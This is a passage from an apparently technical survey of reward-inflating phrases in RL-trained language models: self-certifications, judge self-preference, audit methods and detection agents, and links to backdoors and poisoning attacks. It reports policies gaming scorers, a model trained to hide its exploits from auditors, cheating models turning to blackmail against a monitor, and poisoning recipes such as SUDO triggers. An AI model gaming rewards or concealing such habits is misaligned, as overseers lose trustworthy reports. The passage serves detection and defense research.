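Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the comparisons. The underlying language models had different preferences among the prefixes before training, but those preferences became similar after training on the Reddit data. They also trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, where machines had written the responses, and these models preferred responses without a prefix to responses with either statement of gender. They suggest that a human-sounding introduction looks unnatural in such data. If so, a policy trained against such a reward model could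 lose reward by claiming to be a woman or a man.

None of the prefixes claimed expertise, and the experiment on expert endorsements in *Who Endorsed It?* did not involve grading. Text inside a response can influence a judge. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, include an attack that uses inserted instructions to make a judge select the attacker's response, but an instruction to the judge is much more direct than a credential. Kumar and colleagues' design would also work for credentials, with "I am a lawyer." placed before one of two identical legal answers and a neutral sentence of similar length before the other.

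### Judges that favor their own writing

AI judges can also respond to who wrote an answer even when the answer contains no claim about its author. When a judge compares its own answer with another model's, it tends to favor its own, sometimes even when it's wrong. One explanation is that judges recognize their own style. Fine-tuning a model to recognize its writing better makes it favor that writing more. On reading-comprehension questions, replacing two words of a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose its own wrong answers.

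Style can't be the whole explanation. When the judge paraphrased the other model's answer into its own style, it favored its own wrong answers more often. With the difference in style gone, the judge may have chosen the answer it agreed with.

This preference matters less in GRPO than in a contest between different models. If the policy and the judge are the same model, as in the early *AdvancedIF* experiments, every response in a group should get roughly the same bonus, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average. The responses that most resemble the judge's own writing still get a higher reward, so a policy could drift toward the judge's style over many updates. Deleting a phrase would not remove this resemblance, because it would run through the whole answer. A closing line that named the judge's model as the author could be deleted, but the experiments with synonyms tested only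 recognition from style, not such identity claims.

### Why identity claims may be hard to learn

None of the researchers who reported learned openers, self-certifications or disclaimers describe a policy that began to claim an identity unprompted. The closest example is the offer to listen in Anthropic's boilerplate, which describes the speaker's attitude, not their identity. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this never happens, because most of the searches targeted particular wordings and a credential in one response out of a hundred would be easy to miss.

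Claims about who is speaking are probably hard to learn because they are rare. Developers usually train chat models to present themselves as AI, so a model should seldom introduce itself as a cardiologist unless a prompt asks it to play one. If it did so once in 100,000 responses, the claim would appear about once every 24 steps, at 4,096 responses per step. With an average advantage of 0.08, the claim would need to appear roughly 160 times to stand out from the noise, which would take almost 4,000 steps. The runs that produced other phrases typically lasted a few hundred steps. A much larger bonus could reduce the number of steps needed. In Liu and Wang's experiment, explicit claims of compliance were far more common at the start, at 1 in 541 responses.

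A policy may already write "As an AI language model" in every response to a certain kind of question. GRPO then has no responses without the phrase to compare against, so the phrase gets no advantage, and its frequency alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught it.

Identity claims also fit rubrics poorly. Advice to see a doctor can satisfy a criterion directly, and a self-certification can repeat a criterion's words, but a rubric for medical answers is unlikely to award points for claiming to be a doctor. The claim would probably have to raise the score by making the judge more trusting when grading the other criteria, and some judges might penalize the model for the false claim. If the policy also claimed credentials mostly in its weaker answers, the points those answers lost would offset any bonus from the claim, as seems to have happened with self-praise early in training.

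Lyu and colleagues' method could separate these explanations. A researcher could add "I am a lawyer." to 1–2% of one policy's fine-tuning examples, check that the scorer gives the claim a bonus on otherwise identical answers, and then run reinforcement learning on that policy and on one without the added examples. If the claim spread only in the first policy, its rarity would be the main barrier. If it spread in neither, the bonus was probably too small or the claim tended to accompany worse answers. Role-play data could create the same conditions by accident, because it teaches a policy to introduce itself as a doctor or a lawyer before any scorer has rewarded the claim.

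## How can such phrases be detected?

A developer can find candidate phrases for the removal test by searching saved responses for phrases that became more common during training.

### A working procedure

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, recommends logging the text of each response with its training step, its total reward, the components of that reward and the version of the reward code. A developer who later changes the scorer can then rescore old responses without repeating the run. With such a log, the search for phrases has four steps:

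1. Take responses to the same prompts from an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Count the share of responses that contain each short run of words, and list the phrases that grew most.
2. For each phrase on the list, make matched pairs. Delete the phrase from late responses that have it, and insert it into early responses that lack it.
3. Score both versions of each response with the training scorer, and average the differences.
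4. Show some of the pairs to a trusted reader, without revealing which version is the original. Where a reference answer exists, check whether the high-scoring responses agree with it.

The responses compared should come from matching prompts, because a change of topic also changes the vocabulary. Counting exact words misses habits whose wording varies, so it also helps to have an AI judge read responses in batches. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* used GPT-4o this way and found, besides the "Unfortunately" habit, that Llama models often opened with "Certainly" and closed with "Would you like additional information?"

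A rise in a phrase's frequency doesn't by itself show that the scorer rewards the phrase. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They then had reward models with no preference for the word pick the best of several answers. The more answers the models chose from, the more often the chosen answer contained "AI", because the better answers tended to contain it.

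A reward model trained on rankings of this policy's answers did learn to favor the word "AI". In 1,000 pairs with otherwise similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, and the average score was 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. GPT-4.1, which had produced the rankings, preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4% of similar pairs. The word spreads in both situations, so a developer has to rescore matched pairs to tell them apart.

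Deleting a phrase from a response may leave an awkward gap, and inserting one adds length. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, corrects for such side effects for some traits by subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite. For a phrase, the control can be a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Su's reformatting test, also a transplant, had no such control.

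A developer can also check which phrases a scorer overrates before any policy has adopted them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model, often favors redundant spacing, which few people would think to list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from explanations of a reward model's choices in 50 response pairs, kept those that held up when the responses were edited, and arrived at six candidate biases.

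For master keys, auditors can use exposure to predict which pattern will take hold first and roughly when. Lyu and colleagues recorded such predictions in advance for six runs. In each run, the predicted pattern was the first to take hold, and it did so within the predicted range of steps. This method works only for patterns that the auditor already knows to measure.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer samples 2,000 responses from step 50 of a run and 2,000 from step 400, using the same prompts. The sentence "This answer meets every requirement." appears in 12 of the early responses (0.6%) and 640 of the late ones (32%). The scorer gives rewards between 0 and 1.

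The developer picks 200 late responses with the sentence, each to a different prompt, and deletes it. The original versions score 0.060 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.060 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.060 \pm 0.021$$

or 0.039 to 0.081. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

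Next, the developer takes 200 early responses without the sentence and makes two copies of each, adding the sentence to one and a neutral sentence of the same length to the other. On average, the copy with the self-certification scores 0.041 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and an interval of 0.020 to 0.062. Added length therefore can't explain the whole effect.

Finally, a trusted reader compares 100 of the deletion pairs. The reader judges 74 pairs equally good and prefers the version with the sentence in 12 and the version without it in 14. The net preference for the sentence is −2 percentage points, with an interval of about −12 to +8. This gives no sign that the sentence helps, although 100 pairs are too few to rule out a small benefit.

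The result also shows how much of the reward's growth comes from the sentence. Its frequency rose by 31.4 percentage points and each use adds about 0.060, so the increase in use added roughly 0.019 to the average reward. If that average rose from 0.52 to 0.64 over the run, this is about a sixth of the increase. The rest could come from real improvement or other phrases.

Testing many phrases creates false positives. If a developer tests 40 phrases that have no effect on reward, about two of the 95% confidence intervals would exclude zero by chance, so the developer should use new responses to retest any phrase that appears to raise reward.

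### An agent that reads training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues automated much of this search and tested it on their six runs in which a policy had learned a planted bias. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model with tools for reading a training log. It can read each response's step, prompt, rubric, text and total score, but not the clean judge's score, the bonus or the name of the planted habit.

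The agent samples responses from across the run, looks for a feature that changed, and measures how often it appears at widely spaced steps. It then examines the steps where the feature spreads more closely. In one trial on the HealthBench run with the lexical bias, it noticed the "feel free" closing, narrowed the search and reported an onset at step 91, which matched the reference onset.

The researchers also tested two simpler monitors based on the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. Each monitor read three responses, with the policy's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged every step separately. One was also given the scores. The table shows the onset each method reported.

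| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed | Missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed | Missed |
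| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed | Missed |

RHDA's errors total 120 steps over all six runs. The format run accounts for 82 of these, though RHDA's estimate there is still within the reference range because that habit spread slowly. On the three runs that the fixed monitors caught, the monitors' errors total 217 steps without scores and 300 with scores, compared with 102 for RHDA. A general coding agent using Qwen3.5-plus had errors totaling 198 steps over the same six runs, so RHDA's search method seems to have helped, in addition to its freedom to explore the log. An RHDA audit cost about five cents.

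The fixed monitors probably failed because a habit is rarely recognizable from a single response. An answer about back pain that ends with "feel free to ask more questions" looks like ordinary politeness. The closing becomes suspicious only when it spreads from occasional responses to nearly all of them while the score rises. Small samples can also miss a habit entirely. If a fifth of responses have it, three randomly chosen responses will all lack it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

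Comparing two checkpoints is enough to find a phrase but not to determine when it began. An early version of the agent, which used a different language model, looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run. It recognized the habit but placed its onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

RHDA can also date a phrase accurately but misidentify it. When it ran on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it dated self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but labeled it a formatting template. A developer who acted on that label would fix the wrong thing, so the removal test is still necessary.

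The evaluation also doesn't measure false alarms. All six evaluated runs contained reward hacking, and the researchers don't report what RHDA would have concluded about the two runs in which the policy never learned to exploit the planted bias. The agent also read complete logs after training. During training, it would have had to recognize a trend from its start alone.

### The self-internalization gap

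Mahmoud and colleagues introduced a measure in May 2026 that needs no outside judge. The self-internalization gap compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric $c$ with how it writes when it sees only the question $x$. The policy first answers with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds each answer $y$ with and without the rubric, and average the difference per token:

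$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, c)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative, because these answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.55 with it (invented numbers), $\Delta$ is −0.25. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

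Mahmoud and colleagues measured the gap with ten answers to each of 300 questions. They compared it with a reference score from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which credited a criterion only if all three models agreed. In four training runs, two on medicine and two on science, the gap and the reference score had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 over training and peaked within 100 steps of each other.

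When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the training reward kept rising until or almost until the end, even though the reference score had peaked midway. Over the medical run, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

Longer answers don't explain the result. In each subject, answers grew more in the run with GPT-4o-mini than in the run with the other training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, yet the GPT-4o-mini runs were the ones where the gap stopped closing. The answers written with the rubric in view also kept high reference scores, so where the gap narrowed, the cause wasn't a decline in those answers.

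A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training or look more closely, but it doesn't identify particular phrases. It may also change little in response to self-certification. If a policy praises its answers whether or not it can see the rubric, the praise is probable in both cases and mostly cancels out. The measure also depends on a good rubric, since it tracks progress toward answers written to satisfy that rubric.

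### Can the policy predict the scorer's errors?

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for a warning sign that appears before the exploit. Their measure, PRIME, tests whether a policy can tell that a solution is wrong, predict that the scorer will accept it anyway, and explain why.

Seven models were trained to write programs, which were scored with incomplete tests. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The policy could pass the tests without solving the task, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. A complete set of tests provided the reference score.

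At regular intervals, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of programs and asked about each program's correctness, its likely test result and any loophole. Two AI judges graded the replies from 0 to 5. The main PRIME score is the share of known exploits for which the policy's replies scored at least 4 on all three questions.

The ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, followed by predicting the tests at step 47 and explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained exploitation began at about step 164. The combined score crossed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, but the researchers chose 0.35 to describe the results, not as a warning level set in advance.

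The PRIME score was most useful while the policy still rarely exploited the tests. Checkpoints with high PRIME scores went from exploiting the tests in under 5% of their programs to doing so, 20 steps later, in 37%. Checkpoints with low PRIME scores reached only 25%, even though they started at 15–30%.

PRIME also detected a policy's ability to exploit incomplete tests after the policy had mostly stopped using it. When the researchers switched one policy to the complete tests, its exploitation rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score barely changed. When they brought back the incomplete tests, sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps.

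These results may not carry over to phrases. A policy has to write code deliberately to cheat a test, but it can learn to write "Thought process:" because the updates reinforce every token in a rewarded response. It may not be able to explain why the phrase works. In a similar probe, researchers could show the policy two versions of an answer, one with the phrase and one without, and ask which its grader would score higher. If the policy chose wrong, that wouldn't prove the phrase was harmless.

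Beigi and colleagues could also detect the three abilities in the policy's internal activations a few steps before they appeared in its replies. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies a similar idea while a model is writing and finds that signs of reward hacking often appear in the activations before they reach the final output. It tested the method on only one reward-hacking benchmark.

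### Auditing a model that hides the habit

Researchers can also ask a policy what it has learned. In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. They then used DPO to favor responses that exploited these biases. The model also began to exploit five biases that they had left out of the DPO training, so it had learned something more general than the individual biases it was trained to exploit.

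At this point, the model still revealed its secret when questioned. When a user asked why an answer about photosynthesis ended with film recommendations, it explained that reward models give such endings higher scores. The researchers then trained it to resist questioning, and its confession rate dropped to nearly zero, even when the automated interrogator had already been given the secret.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a sign of the exploitation in the model's internal activations using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. One feature became active where the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or telling people to vote. But it also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew what the model was hiding when they found the feature. They didn't run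 a new auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor who lacked that knowledge.

Matched pairs don't depend on the model reporting its habits honestly. The film recommendations are still visible in its answers, so an auditor with access to the scorer can delete them and see how the score changes. Counting phrases could still miss habits that depend on the topic. If a model put chocolate in every recipe, the word would barely register in a count across thousands of mixed prompts, so it is safer to count separately for each kind of task.

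### What these methods miss

Lists of forbidden words flag legitimate text. When OpenAI looked for other creatures that its models mentioned too often, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Rules work better when the exploit is the whole response. Lyu and colleagues' detectors ignored any response with real mathematical work, so they flagged none of 12,500 correct reference solutions. For the same reason, they would miss self-praise at the end of a real solution.

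Lists also miss exploits that nobody anticipated. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports stories in which a trained model inserted stray non-English tokens mid-sentence. A general measure of repeated word sequences may catch some unlisted habits. In the same study, this measure rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after ordinary rubric training, but it doesn't show which words to remove.

Totals and averages can look normal while a policy learns a phrase that raises its reward. OpenAI says that no drop in evaluation scores or spike in training metrics drew attention to the goblins, and "goblin" was on the list of words to check only because a safety researcher had noticed it. Sudden changes in response length or KL divergence can reveal a collapse into bare openers, but one extra sentence hardly affects either. A low rate of detected exploits can also be falsely reassuring. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report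 on a language model trained on agent tasks, puts confirmed reward hacking below 2% throughout training, but that figure excludes any hacking its graders didn't confirm.

Phrases are hardest to detect when every available scorer rewards them. Comparing the training scorer with GPT-4.1 exposed the preference for "AI" only because GPT-4.1 didn't share it. Using several judges doesn't help if they all follow the same flawed rubric. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric. When they graded without it, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%.

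Deleting a phrase and rescoring the response measures how much the phrase raises the reward, even if all scorers agree about it. Their agreement can't show whether the phrase deserves that reward. If the phrase claims that the answer is correct, a reference answer or a regrading that requires quoted evidence can show whether the claim is true. If the phrase offers reassurance or sounds confident, human readers may be the only check left, and they may like it for the same reasons as the people whose choices trained the scorer.

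## Are these phrases a kind of backdoor, and does the habit spread?

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. A scorer that grades most answers sensibly but scores them too highly when they contain "Thought process:" nearly fits this definition. The policy learns to write the trigger rather than react to it.

The best-known backdoors in this kind of training come from an attacker. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to some prompts and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. If the attack succeeds, the trained model behaves safely until a user types the secret word, and then it complies with harmful requests.

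Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, moved the trigger from the prompt to the response. They tampered with the training data of an AI judge so that it gave high scores to any response containing the trigger, which could be as short as "cf". Such a trigger is much closer to a reward-inflating phrase, but the table shows some differences.

| | Backdoor in a policy (Rando and Tramèr) | Backdoor in a judge (Tong and colleagues) | Reward-inflating phrase |
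|---|---|---|---|
| Who put it there | A dishonest annotator | Someone who tampers with the judge's data or weights | Usually nobody |
| Which model reacts to it | The policy | The judge | The scorer |
| Where the trigger appears | In the user's prompt | In the graded response | In the graded response |
| Who writes the trigger | The attacker | A model that the attacker trained to write it | The policy, which finds it in training |
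| Who knows of it | The attacker | The attacker | Nobody, until someone audits the scorer or reads the responses |

In experiments by Tong and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. An attacker with full control over the poisoned examples raised the score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The weakest attacker couldn't change any grades and could only place the trigger in responses that already had top marks, but still inflated the score by 20%.

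The weakest attack is the most informative here because every grade was honest and the trigger was only more common in good responses than in bad ones. A reward model can learn to give higher scores to a stock phrase in the same way, without an attacker.

### From poisoned comparisons to a changed policy

A planted preference reaches the policy only if the comparisons bias the scorer, the biased scorer selects responses containing the phrase, and training on those choices makes the policy write the phrase more often.

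Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tested how a planted phrase affects a reward model, but did not train a policy with that model. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of about a tenth of the preferred responses in a dataset of 700,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on it. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model, added the prefix to a random 5–50% of them, and had the reward model choose the best answer. It chose answers with the prefix more often than a second reward model trained on the same data with a correction for such artifacts.

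Some arithmetic shows how much selection alone can do. If a share $p$ of the answers have the prefix and the reward model ignores it, a share $p$ of the chosen answers will have it too. If the reward model always prefers the prefix, a chosen answer will have it whenever at least one of the $N$ candidates does:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 5%, the chance that at least one candidate contains the phrase is 34% for 8 candidates and 96% for 64. Such a phrase could therefore appear in nearly every chosen answer, and a policy trained on those answers would learn it quickly. But Liu and colleagues added the prefix by hand and trained no policy in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that a policy would have found the prefix itself.

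In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to mention a company or group, such as Coca Cola, favorably or unfavorably, with no trigger in the prompt. The comparisons the attacker added made up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. On average, reward models trained on the altered data scored a reply with the wanted mention above the reply people had originally preferred in 80–95% of cases, compared with 14–67% for reward models trained on clean data.

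They then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy in three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote 32 replies to every prompt and learned from the one that the reward model scored highest. The wanted mentions spread in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. In ten of the twelve combinations with favorable sentiment, the policy ended up making them in at least 95% of its replies, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the target. These mentions, such as a plug for Coca Cola in an unrelated answer, are reward-inflating phrases.

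However, the attacker had also put the wanted replies into the example answers the policy learned from before reinforcement learning, so the policy already mentioned the target sometimes. The attack succeeded whenever these mentions appeared in more than 5.3% of the starting policy's samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that biasing the reward model alone would probably work only for targets that a clean policy already mentions often enough. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found for master keys.

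For layout, Zhang and colleagues' experiments with bold type and lists cover the same chain.

Rando and Tramèr found that the backdoor was much easier to put into the reward model than to pass on to the policy. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, was enough to damage a reward model based on Llama 2. When "SUDO" was in the prompt, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the safer response higher fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. But the attack didn't reliably reach the policy until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. At 3%, it worked only if the policy trained for twice as long or the attacker poisoned conversations about a single topic.

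They suggest that this training is robust because it already has to work with annotators who often disagree. Another reason may be that the trigger was in the prompt. The policy trained on the same prompts as the reward model, so with 0.5% poisoning, it could earn the corrupted reward only on the roughly one prompt in 200 that contained "SUDO". A phrase in the response can earn its bonus on any prompt, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how much bias in the comparisons a developer can tolerate before a phrase spreads.

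Later work describes attacks that don't depend on a reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack in which 0.5% poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a small amount of poisoned data planted a trigger during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The trigger made the model bypass its safety training. *GREAT* (2025) studies triggers that aren't a fixed word, so that the backdoor also responds to wordings missing from the poisoned data. All of these attacks put the backdoor in the policy, so they offer little evidence about phrases that a policy learns because they raise its score.

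None of these experiments traces an accidental phrase back to its source. That would mean finding the ordinary comparisons that made a reward model favor the phrase, retraining without them, and checking that the policy no longer learns it.

### Is "backdoor" the right word?

Baumgärtner and colleagues describe their result as a backdoor in the reward model, although it needs no secret word in the prompt. They also compare it to reward hacking, except that an attacker put the shortcut into the reward model on purpose. Phrases that raise reward without such an attack could similarly be called unintended backdoors.

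The strongest support for this view is that planted and natural triggers are equally hard to detect with ordinary accuracy tests. Rando and Tramèr's reward model scored 74.1% on clean test pairs after they poisoned 10% of its training data, compared with 73.1% without poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models also kept their accuracy on clean pairs. Ordinary tests also missed the vulnerability to master keys in Qwen2.5-72B, a model nobody is known to have poisoned. In all three cases, a developer would have to test the trigger itself to find the problem.

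The term "backdoor" fits milder biases less well, and it would mean little if it covered every small preference. A planted trigger is meant to override everything else in the response, whereas an affirmative tone might add a few hundredths of a point to the reward and matter only when two responses would otherwise score almost the same.

The word "backdoor" fits the policy even less well. A backdoored policy looks safe in testing and misbehaves when someone who knows the trigger uses it. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained wrote its bare opener almost every time, whoever asked the question. The habit wasn't hidden and had no trigger to discover. The word also suggests an intruder, which could lead a developer to look for a dishonest annotator when the comparisons came from honest ones.

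On balance, "unplanted backdoor" fairly describes a scorer that accepts master keys, but it is usually misleading for the policy that learns to write them. The term fits a policy better when its habit depends on the prompt. For example, ChatGPT's goblins appeared mostly under the "Nerdy" personality, so the instruction that selected this personality worked rather like an unintended trigger.

Researchers can also train a policy to hide such habits, as in the auditing game. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines a model from that game. Its method compares the scores that models give to possible next tokens to look for words that fine-tuning has affected. It found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which match supposed reward-model biases about recipes and code. On Spanish or multilingual text, it found words for colors, which match a supposed preference for color words in Spanish responses. These biases are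 hidden and conditional only because researchers built the model that way.

### How a habit can become conditional

Other data in the training mix may also make a habit conditional by accident. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-8B was instructed to answer in German and wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the copy answered in German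 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for equally long on the original 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

The explanation they propose is that the poisoned examples always combine the trigger with the task, so training can attribute the trait to either one. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the trigger. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

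$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Because $a$ is much smaller than $c$, training on poisoned data alone links the trait to the task, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation.

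With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated examples ($q = 0$) leaves it at 0.03. These constants were chosen to illustrate the idea, so the resemblance to the measured 0% and 72.0% isn't a test of the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

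The effect also appeared without hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use outdated 19th-century bird names for a user called Michael. Adding examples that used modern bird names for other users raised the rate of responses in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. The persona appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned Michael.

For reward-inflating phrases, the risk would come mostly from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Suppose one teacher writes medical answers that claim to meet the rubric, and another writes answers on other subjects without that claim. The policy could learn to make the claim only on medical questions, and an evaluation on history or physics would miss the habit. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that learn from several specialized teachers. Their language-model experiments used supervised fine-tuning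 on two fairly small models, and nobody has shown the effect with a self-certification, so it remains a possibility to check for.

### Does a harmless exploit change other behavior?

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. If learning reward-inflating phrases had the same effect, a needless sentence could be a sign that the model also misbehaves in other ways.

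School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor, Chua and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest test with harmless material. Each example pairs a short, low-stakes task, such as writing a poem or a simple function, with a stated evaluation criterion and an assistant's answer that games the criterion. Models fine-tuned on these examples then gamed new tasks, including more realistic ones. Some of the models also became misaligned in other ways.

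Clarke and colleagues used the dataset to test a precaution called *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to game to each training example that contains gaming. The model is meant to associate gaming with the instruction and not do it otherwise. They instructed Qwen3-8B that its only goal was to pass a grading script. They trained it on sets of 970 examples, varied the share that contained gaming, and then asked it unrelated questions.

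| Training examples | Misaligned responses with the grading instruction | Misaligned responses with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.3% | Not much different |
| All gaming | 6.7% | Not much different |
| 20% gaming, 80% ordinary answers | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% gaming, 73% ordinary answers | 15.7% | 3.7% |

Training on gaming alone therefore had little effect, and the instruction became a trigger only when training also included ordinary answers for contrast. A similar instruction also raised the rate, to 9.5% in the 20% mixture. These are the highest rates each run reached with the grading instruction, so they may overstate the effect at the end of training.

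All the results from School of Reward Hacks come from supervised training, so they may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The model imitates complete answers that it didn't write, and in the original experiments every one of them games a criterion. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on its own text, in which a self-certification may be one sentence at the end of an honest attempt. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, self-certification became common after supervised fine-tuning but stayed rare after on-policy distillation, which suggests that this difference can matter.

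Some results from reinforcement learning support the objection. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat on a wide range of programming tasks, and cheated on some new ones too, but showed almost no broader misalignment. Both models did become misaligned after supervised training on insecure code. The training differed in content as well as method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the method.

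Supervised training isn't necessary for a habit to spread. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, with a prompt that hinted at ways to pass them by cheating. The policy learned to cheat nearly every time. It also became more misaligned on a set of ten measures, which included whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Misalignment didn't increase in policies that never learned to cheat. It increased little, if at all, when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, even though the policy still learned to cheat.

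Jose and Stastny's explanation is that a model's original training data already links cheating on tests with being untrustworthy in general, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes less trustworthy in other ways. To test whether such links matter, they fine-tuned the model on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people or systems that judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions, while a model that learned to cheat without reading the documents did not show this change.

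If this explanation is right, how far a habit spreads should depend on what the model associates with it. "Thought process:" and "feel free to ask more questions" are ordinary phrases with no obvious link to dishonesty. Falsely stating that an answer is "at least 7000 words long" is closer to lying, so self-certifications seem more likely than openers or good wishes to spread into other behavior. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent praise and false agreement largely separately, which is another reason not to expect every flattering habit to bring worse ones with it.

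The researchers who documented learned phrases did not report tests for emergent misalignment, so this ranking is a guess.

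## Does a KL penalty prevent them?

A KL penalty can keep a reward-inflating phrase rare, but only if its coefficient β is large enough relative to the bonus the phrase earns. In the runs where policies learned bare openers and self-certifications, β was probably far too small. A β large enough to suppress a phrase also tends to limit everything else the policy could learn.

### The odds of one phrase

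For any prompt, one policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. At that maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so $r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ must have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

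Now pair each response that lacks the phrase with the same response plus the phrase. Suppose the phrase always adds $\Delta$ to the reward, and the reference model uses it in a share $p_0$ of responses, whatever else they contain. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the version with the phrase by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. This holds for every pair, so it also holds for the phrase's overall frequency $p$:

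$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

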